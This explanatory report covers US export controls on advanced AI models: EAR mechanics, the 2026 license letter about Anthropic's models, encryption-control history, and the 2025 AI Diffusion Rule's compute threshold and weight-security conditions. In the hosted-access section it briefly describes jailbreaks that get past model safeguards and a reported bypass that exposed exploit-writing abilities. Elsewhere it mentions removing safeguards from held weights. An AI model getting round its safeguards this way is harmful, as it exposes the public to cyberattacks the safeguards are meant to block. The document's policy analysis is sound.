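# Export Controls on Advanced AI Models

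## How export control works and where AI models fit

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to obtain an export license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

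Export control is the branch of trade law under which a government requires permission before certain things leave the country or reach certain people. In the United States, the State Department runs the rules for weapons, the Treasury runs most sanctions, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate exports of nuclear technology and reactor parts. Most of what remains, chiefly civilian items that also have military uses, falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Their drafters had in mind machine tools, chips, blueprints and programs, which people ship, carry or send. People can move an AI model in those ways too, but they can also use it from abroad while it stays on a server in the United States,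 and much of the legal difficulty in 2026 comes from that difference.

### From item to license

Under the EAR, a transaction needs no license unless the regulations affirmatively require one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*.

The regulations still apply very widely. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, every item inside the United States, even an office chair, is "subject to the EAR", as is every item of US origin wherever it is now. The same is true of some foreign products that contain enough controlled US content or are made with US technology or equipment. The phrase means that BIS has jurisdiction over the item, not necessarily that an exporter needs a license.

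Whether an export is restricted depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what other support the exporter gives, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. BIS bases ten general prohibitions on these facts, and two of those prohibitions matter most for AI models.

Under General Prohibition One, the exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List to find its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN entry lists BIS's reasons for controlling the item, and a separate chart shows which reasons require a license for each country. If any of the item's reasons requires a license for the destination, the exporter must get one or qualify for a published exception.

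General Prohibition Five restricts exports based on who will use an item and for what purpose. It covers any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the list, if the exporter knows that the item is going to a forbidden recipient or will be used for a forbidden purpose. Most exceptions to the list-based rule do not apply here.

The first digit of an ECCN gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion and space vehicles (9), and the letter gives one of five groups: equipment (A), testing and production gear (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The code 4E091, which BIS created for model weights in January 2025, thus covers technology in the computer category. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule that created this code, but its text was still in the regulations in August 2026. Items not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can mostly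 be exported without a license, unless the destination, user or use triggers another prohibition.

BIS can require a license for a model either by putting the model on its public control list or by acting on the risk that a particular user or use presents.

### What counts as an export

The everyday sense of "export" covers only part of the legal one. BIS wrote the current definitions in a 2016 rule, published in the Federal Register (2016), which was also meant to bring the treatment of electronically sent and stored material up to date. There are four of them to know:

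- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a file to Toronto is an export.
- A *reexport* happens when an item that is already abroad, and still subject to the EAR, moves on to a second foreign country.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, as when a buyer in Dubai passes a server to the firm next door.
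- A *deemed export* happens inside the United States, when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing. If a French engineer in a California laboratory reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the laboratory has exported it to France. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, foreign persons are people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and entities incorporated elsewhere.

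A company that gives someone a password, decryption key or network access code, knowing that this will release controlled technology or software, needs the same authorization it would need to hand over the material itself.

The deemed export rule makes the distinction between software and technology important. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and technology as the information someone needs to develop, make, install, run, service or rebuild an item. For example, a compiled program for steering a milling machine is software, while the drawings a factory could use to build the machine are technology.

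Model weights do not fit clearly into either the software or the technology category. They are the numbers that training produces, and they do nothing until separate code runs them, so they do not look much like a program. To count as technology, however, they must be information necessary for making or using some other item, and it is not obvious which item. The definition does list "models" among the forms of technology, next to diagrams and formulae. Mayer Brown trace that wording back to at least 1996, so it is poor evidence that the word was meant to cover AI. The 2025 rule put weights in the technology group by giving them an E code, but it did not address whether a whole model, as opposed to its weights, is technology.

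Showing technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export, but giving that colleague object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not. An AI company would therefore have to check the citizenship of the engineers who work with its model weights if the weights counted as controlled technology, but not if they counted as object code.

### Letters to a single company

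The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also create a license requirement by writing to one company. Lawyers call the notice an is-informed letter because BIS uses it to inform the company that it now needs a license for named items, users or uses. Nine provisions of the EAR allow this, according to section 744.1. They cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military users, and a few narrower subjects such as certain cameras. Under the same section, an exporter that receives a notice while goods are on their way must stop the shipment and apply for a license.

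In June 2026, Commerce relied on one of the nine, section 744.22 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used by or diverted to the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial. The June letter also cited a section of ECRA that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

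The item need not be on the control list, and this is deliberate. When BIS amended the procedure in 2008, it explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it wanted a better way to stop items, listed or not, that might end up in weapons proliferation. Covering unlisted items also makes the procedure suitable for new technology, because officials can act before anyone has agreed on a technical definition of what they are controlling.

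Who may send such a letter depends on the provision. Under section 744.21, which covers military end users, specific notice may come only from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or at that official's direction. Oral notice must be followed by written notice within two working days. Section 744.22 has no equivalent language. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

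Section 744.22 lets BIS choose between a public notice in the Federal Register and a specific notice, sent as a letter to one party. The government does not publish the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Keeping them private seems reasonable for an ordinary letter about one supplier and one suspect customer. It works less well when the letter sets policy for a whole class of products, because competitors cannot tell whether the same reasoning applies to them.

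BIS had used is-informed letters for years on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2022 it sent them to chip companies before a public rule of October 7 that imposed new license requirements on many chip exports and related activities involving China. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a trade lawyer described the letters as a growing practice and a way for BIS to act ahead of its own efforts to regulate emerging technology. Just Security also describes them as frequent precursors of broader public restrictions. The earlier letters usually concerned particular counterparties, whereas the June order covered every foreign person.

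Commerce can use a letter to remove a requirement it imposed by letter, without the steps of a formal rule. On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). A June 30 letter lifted the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

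### Published material falls outside

An exclusion that matters a great deal for AI covers unclassified technology and software that the owner has "published". Such material is not subject to the EAR, so it needs no license under them for any destination. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines publishing as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes posting it on a public website, making it available in a library, presenting it at an open conference, or distributing it through subscriptions that anyone may buy. It also includes sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal with the intention that it become public if accepted. Another provision excludes information and software that arise from fundamental research.

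The exclusion appears to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone, including a laboratory in Beijing, may download from the internet. Some doubt could remain where the developer's license limits who may redistribute the weights, since the rule refers to dissemination without restrictions.

BIS keeps two kinds of published file subject to the EAR. One is encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. The other is any file posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Like model weights, these files are used by a machine rather than just read by a person. Nobody has added weights to the exceptions, but the firearms clause shows that BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material when it thinks a downloadable file is dangerous enough.

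### How a model reaches a foreign user

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. They can also train it further, for instance to remove the developer's restrictions. Companies such as Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell *hosted access*. The customer sends a prompt through an app or a programming interface, and the provider runs the model on its servers and sends back only the answer. The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts.

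Hosted access also lets the provider maintain *safeguards*, the training, automated filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past them. Jailbreaks matter for export policy because a foreign customer of a hosted model normally receives only what the safeguards let through, and a jailbreak can give that customer more without any transfer of the weights. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says the June order followed a US company's warning about a bypass that gave users access to cybersecurity abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

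Selling or sending the weights to someone abroad is the simplest case, since it is a transmission out of the United States. Storing them in a foreign data center is more complicated. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if it is encrypted end to end to federal standards or an equivalent, and nobody outside the exchange gets the means to decrypt it. This exclusion does not apply if the owner intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An encrypted backup in Ireland can meet these terms. A working copy fits the exclusion less well, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a developer that sends a readable copy to a foreign server has clearly sent an item abroad.

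Giving a foreign engineer in the United States access to model weights can be a "deemed export" even if nothing crosses a border, but only if the weights count as technology under the export rules. At an office abroad, giving access to a national of a third country can be a "deemed reexport", although BIS exempts many regular employees, including some nationals of allied countries and others whom the employer has screened.

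Lawyers disagree most about hosted access. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the view that remote use of software is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code, but the June order treated access to a model as a release.

In the table, "covered" means that the act counts as an export or a related regulated activity. A covered act needs a license only if the item, destination, user or use requires one.

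| Route | What crosses a border | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a recipient abroad | The whole file | Covered |
| Storing the weights in a foreign data center | The whole file, encrypted or readable | Left out if the encryption and location meet the conditions; covered if the developer sends a readable copy |
| Publishing the weights | The whole file, to anyone who downloads it | Left out, if the public may pass the file on freely |
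| Offering hosted access | Prompts and answers; the weights stay put | Disputed |
| Letting a foreign employee in the United States work on the weights | Nothing | Covered if weights are technology or source code, which remains disputed |

This pattern is odd from a security point of view. The EAR do not restrict publishing a model, which gives away the most, permanently and to everyone, yet in June Commerce shut off hosted access, which gives away the least. This is because the exclusion for published material dates from a time when the main worry was interference with books, teaching and research, and because a private letter can only restrict access that a company still controls.

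### Denying rivals and selling to everyone else

The older aim of export control is to keep a capability away from rivals. Section 744.22 is a clear example, since it lists military intelligence services and sets a presumption of denial for exports to them. If a model can find unknown software flaws, the argument for keeping it from those services is much the same as for any other weapon component.

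American governments also want American companies to sell abroad. Foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips and models, and customers who build their businesses and public services on American systems come to depend on them. That dependence gives Washington influence, which it would lose if those customers bought from China. Until June 2026 the Trump administration leaned towards promoting sales of models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's rule covering model weights, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

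A single rule can serve both aims. In January 2026, BIS changed its policy for chips up to a certain level of computing power and memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Federal Register, 2026). It now reviews sales of these chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Under the same rule, BIS still presumes denial when a company with headquarters or a parent in China wants the chips for use in most other countries.

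The conflict takes a different form with AI models because a chip keeps working after US policy changes, while a hosted model stops working when the provider closes the customer's account. This makes hosted access safer to sell, since the provider can end it if a customer turns out to be acting for a rival's military. But buyers risk losing access, which gives foreign customers a reason to look for open-weight models, including Chinese ones, that they can run on their own machines.

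## Earlier controls on software: encryption and satellite image analysis

The United States restricted exports of encryption for nearly half a century, during which the restricted products changed from machines to computer code. In January 2020 it also restricted exports of a type of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. People can copy code and model weights at almost no cost, and a regulator cannot recall a copy of either that has gone abroad.

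### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the years after the Second World War almost all its buyers were military, and in 1954 the United States put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons and military equipment. Civilian demand came in the 1960s, when banks needed to protect wire transfers. In the 1970s the government introduced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key for general commercial use. Companies such as IBM then applied for export licenses case by case.

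US officials wanted to be able to read foreign communications. In testimony quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the US government. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described how this aim conflicted with the needs of American businesses, which had to protect their own information, and with the interests of American manufacturers, which wanted to sell encryption products to those businesses and to others.

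Personal computers made the old system hard to run. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program that soon spread over the internet, and federal investigators opened a criminal case against him. In 1992 the software companies' trade group, the Software Publishers Association, reached a deal with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The deal let companies export programs that used either of two ciphers after a review of seven or fifteen days, if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

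A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys. An eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The last column below is calculated for a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
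| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

An agency that could afford to run 65,536 such machines could try every 56-bit key in 18 minutes too. No realistic number of machines would be enough to do the same for 128-bit keys. The 40-bit limit therefore let American companies export only encryption that the NSA, and before long many other people, could break.

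Export controls also weakened encryption within the United States. Netscape offered a US edition of its early web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The US edition was inconvenient enough to get that most users, even Americans, ended up with the weaker one.

### Longer keys in return for key recovery

By 1996 the limit had influential critics, including the National Research Council, which had studied the controls for two years at the request of Congress. According to Tech Monitor, the council recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the threshold as technology improved. It warned that foreign companies would supply whatever American ones could not. It also opposed any immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of the key that officials can obtain.

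The Clinton administration accepted some of this. In late 1996 the president moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and both departments published the necessary rules on December 30. The State Department kept control of encryption designed or adapted for military use, according to its *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996).

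The Commerce Department then offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery", a way to decrypt messages without the user's help, by the end of 1998. Officials would give up some of their ability to break exported products by trying keys, but would gain another way to read messages. The offer's weakness was that foreign customers, such as banks, had little reason to buy products that might let the US government decrypt their messages.

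The administration retreated within two years. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger ones for certain buyers such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could, after a technical review, export encryption with keys of any length to most users outside "terrorist countries". The Commerce Department put the new policy into its regulations in January 2000 and added an exception for publicly available source code.

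The bargaining happened largely in private. Vendors told the National Research Council that being at the mercy of the regulators gave them a considerable incentive not to complain publicly.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Academics had less to lose by complaining. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. When he asked the State Department about publishing it, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the code, an explanatory paper or a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued in 1995, and officials later dropped their claim to the paper.

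In May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express exact ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before anyone hears it. Such a scheme needs firm limits on official discretion, and this one had almost none. Officials could refuse a license if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and courts could not review a refusal.

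The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The majority answered that code does not lose the protection given to speech because it has a practical function. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people want encryption code in order to use it, so exporting it is more like supplying a machine than publishing an article. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to Bernstein's own work.

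The 1999 opinion binds no court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but lost in 2003 for lack of standing, the legal right to bring the suit.

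Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, got a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on a course website and, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, worried about whether the rules allowed foreign students in the class. The Commerce Department decided that the controls covered four of five programs. It also decided that he could freely export a textbook chapter on paper but would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

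In April 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code can do matters at a later step, when a court judges whether a restriction is justified. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it, though national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The court sent the case back for review under the January 2000 rules without deciding whether the controls were constitutional, but its holding on source code still stands.

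Neither case settles the status of model weights. Both courts relied on the fact that people read source code, but nobody learns much by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. In that respect weights are closer to object code, and the Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, and that under *Junger* the government cannot dismiss expression merely because it also does something useful.

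### Why the controls gave way

The encryption rules required a license to export source code on a floppy disk but not the same code in a book, which anyone with a scanner could convert back to a digital file. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but by then the encryption program PGP had been on the internet for years. License requirements could delay a program's first lawful export but could do little to control later copies.

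Meanwhile, the commercial cost of the controls was growing, because online shopping and banking needed strong encryption and foreign buyers who could not get it from American companies could look elsewhere. Lawsuits added pressure, but they were probably not the main reason the government relaxed the controls. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that a constitutional claim was about the only way for an exporter to get into court. The trial court in *Bernstein* ruled against the controls in 1996 and 1997, but the government got the court's injunction suspended during the appeal, and it began retreating from key recovery in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled. The 1998 relaxation also favored commercial buyers, which suggests that lost sales mattered more than the lawsuits.

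Officials still kept the technical reviews, the restrictions on "terrorist countries" and the State Department's control of military encryption. A programmer who posted encryption source code publicly had to notify Commerce but did not need a review. The government had also gained time, because for most of the 1990s the encryption in common use, at home and abroad, was weaker than the technology allowed.

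### The 2020 control on satellite image software

Twenty years after the encryption rules loosened, BIS restricted a piece of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a license requirement for every destination except Canada. It covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyze satellite and similar imagery automatically. To fall under the control, the software had to do all of the following:

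- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation;
- train the network on them;
- use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The rule would not have covered a program that did the same work without a graphical interface. It would also have excluded general tools for training neural networks because, as the law firm Paul Hastings noted, software counted only if it was developed for satellite image analysis. The trained network by itself would not have met the description either. The rule was still demanding for companies with covered software because, as another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warned, it also applied to deemed exports to foreign employees.

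The control's narrow wording reads like a product description, perhaps because it was written with one product in mind. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020) inferred that someone had asked the government to classify a particular product, previously EAR99, and that officials had decided to restrict it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled satellite image analysis software under a temporary category, 0Y521. The Y stands for the letter of the product group, so the software was listed as 0D521. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the category for items that deserve control but have no entry on the control list. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item, and companies cannot contest the classification through the normal appeals process. A listing lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, by a year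 each time, if the United States has proposed a shared control to the relevant international group. For any further extension, the Under Secretary must find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

The relevant group for the satellite software was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States submitted its proposal in the first year, but because of the pandemic the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the subject in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the control both times, the second time to January 6, 2023.

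The control on satellite image analysis software appears to have lapsed on January 6, 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, in the version in force in June 2026, still lists the software but gives that date as the day it becomes EAR99, and the amendment history shows no later extension. The table also still lists an epoxy whose classification was due to end in 2016, so being listed does not mean that a control is in force.

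Like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the 0Y521 procedure lets Commerce act without first asking for public comment. BIS signed the satellite rule on December 17, 2019, and it took effect on publication less than three weeks later. But a 0Y521 rule is public, has an end date and requires the agreement of two other departments, whereas Commerce sent the Anthropic letter privately and without review by any other agency.

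### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Model weights most closely resemble encryption code once they are public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that open-weight models are so easy to copy and spread across borders that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain them. In the 1990s, a license requirement for PGP had little effect on the copies already abroad, which supports that view.

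Making a competitive model is much harder than writing an encryption program. A graduate student could put an encryption method into four pages of code, but training a leading model takes many advanced chips. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group, that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Foreign supply, which did much to undermine the encryption controls, should therefore grow more slowly for AI models. But Chinese developers have released capable open-weight models despite US limits on chip sales, so it is uncertain how much more slowly it will grow.

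The comparison with encryption is even weaker for hosted models, because a government can restrict access to them after foreign customers have started using them. An encryption program kept working once its buyer took it abroad, so officials could stop it only before it left the country.

The encryption rules also let companies export weaker versions of their products. The limit was based on key length, a single number that anyone could check, so Netscape could ship a 40-bit edition abroad and keep a 128-bit edition at home. There is no equivalent number for how dangerous an AI model is, so BIS used the amount of training computation as a substitute in its January 2025 rule on model weights.

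## The 2025 rule on model weights and its repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most others. It also introduced the first BIS controls on model weights, requiring a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private.

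The rule took legal effect immediately, before the public had commented, but companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The Trump administration decided that month not to enforce it, so the controls on weights never operated in practice.

### Why BIS chose weights

A working AI model consists of an architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), supporting code and weights. Developers often publish the architecture and code, and competitors can sometimes reverse engineer them, but training new weights takes months and thousands of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore thought that a rival could do little with the architecture and code alone.

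The rule's limits on chips and on model weights would each achieve little without the other, because a foreign laboratory could either obtain finished weights or buy enough chips to train its own model.

BIS also worried that a leak would be permanent, and that whoever held the weights could more easily remove the safeguards. For example, it said, a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could use all of the model's abilities indefinitely. Its concerns included help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance.

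BIS wanted model weights to spread slowly and securely, giving officials and developers time to study each generation of models and prepare protections. It was willing to let some weights leave the United States because American developers may need copies in foreign data centers to serve customers there well.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The new control list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are all the values a model learns in training, and the rule used the word to mean model weights. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and cleaning the data.

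The Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count operations for a simple network, in which every input connects to every output:

1. A layer with I inputs and O outputs has N = I × O parameters.
2. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results. That takes 2N operations.
3. To work out how each parameter should change, it needs about twice as many again, or 4N.
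4. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost 6 × N × D.

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models. The third has a trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only a tenth of them on each token.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
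|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Below the threshold |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above it |
| 100 billion, out of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Below it |

A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was affected. BIS set it there deliberately because officials thought it was too late to control models trained with less computation. Copies of those models were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones.

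BIS also tried to stop developers from training a small model on a large model's output to stay under the threshold. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

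Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 percent of them on text generated by a private model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Together, the two models' training operations total at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new model needs a license. If the share is 8 percent, the developer doesn't count the private model's operations, and the new model stays far below the threshold.

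### What the count misses

BIS called training computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Computation is useful as a measure because developers set a computing budget before training and so know the figure early, whereas nobody can know in advance how well a model will write malicious code.

As training methods improve, however, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The quality of the training data also affects ability, but a token from a chemistry textbook adds as much to the operation count as one from an advertisement.

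The compute threshold also does not account for what a model was trained on. One danger the Bureau of Industry and Security cited was that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help an amateur make a weapon. Such a model could be much smaller than a leading chatbot and take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The threshold would count the training that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the computing used to run the model afterwards. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a trillion-parameter model uses about 10¹⁵ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10¹⁷, a hundred times as many, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. Two models with the same training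 total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for someone with plenty of computing power.

### Open-weight models and a threshold that could rise

Published weights were already outside the EAR, and BIS left them there. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, for example, and small companies had built some of the best translation tools on them. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

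A developer that could not get a license to send its weights to a bank in Warsaw could therefore still post them online. BIS could reasonably reply that companies with leading closed models guard their weights carefully and have strong commercial reasons not to publish them.

A second exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. To apply it, officials would have had to:

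- find the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks;
- estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods;
- exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the technical judgment to the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An exporter could rely on opinions published by those two bodies, rely on BIS guidance, or ask BIS to classify its model.

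In effect, the threshold was either 10²⁶ operations or the estimated number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, American companies could have exported the weights of closed models up to that level without a license. To give companies some certainty, BIS specified that the estimate should not fall when training methods improved. The estimate would have been hard to make, because officials would have had to choose the benchmarks and then work out how many operations it would take to train a model that nobody had trained.

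Many companies train an open-weight model further and keep the result private. BIS left these models outside 4E091 unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the estimate for the best open model, whichever was higher. (The explanatory preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list entry gave 2.5 × 10²⁵.) For example, a company could take a published model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and add 2 × 10²⁵ without needing a license, even though the total is above 10²⁶. If it added 3 × 10²⁵, it would need a license unless the estimate for the best open model was high enough to raise the limit.

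### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied worldwide, but BIS created an exception for companies from the United States and 18 other places. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had measures to prevent diversion (the passing of an item to a forbidden user or use) and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

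The rule depended most on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The table follows the regulation as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies.

| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights would go | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a favored place | Anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | No license, if the storage site met the security conditions |
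| United States or a favored place | Macau or an embargoed country | License required |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere | License required, with a presumption of denial |

A French cloud company could therefore have stored controlled weights in Poland, but a Polish one could not have received them without a license, even at a site in Paris. In this respect the rule put Polish companies in the same position as Chinese ones. The rule was less strict about chips for Polish companies, since BIS would presume approval of their license applications until Poland had used up its quota.

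BIS also waived the license requirement for deemed exports to foreign staff who were permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a favored place. Most AI developers therefore would not have had to sort their engineers by citizenship.

### Guarding weights abroad

A company using the exception had to store the weights in a data center that met federal standards for highly sensitive systems, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor. Under the conditions copied by AGORA, the server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator also had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

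The weights also had to be stored on machines that held no other organization's data. The operator had to examine every connection that could give someone access to the weights, and set and enforce a maximum rate for outgoing data. If that rate would let a thief extract the weights within six months, the operator could give access only through a narrow, reviewed programming interface.

This was a strict limit. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a thief could copy them all in that time at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A busy hosted service would also exceed that rate, but such a service normally works through a programming interface anyway.

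Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

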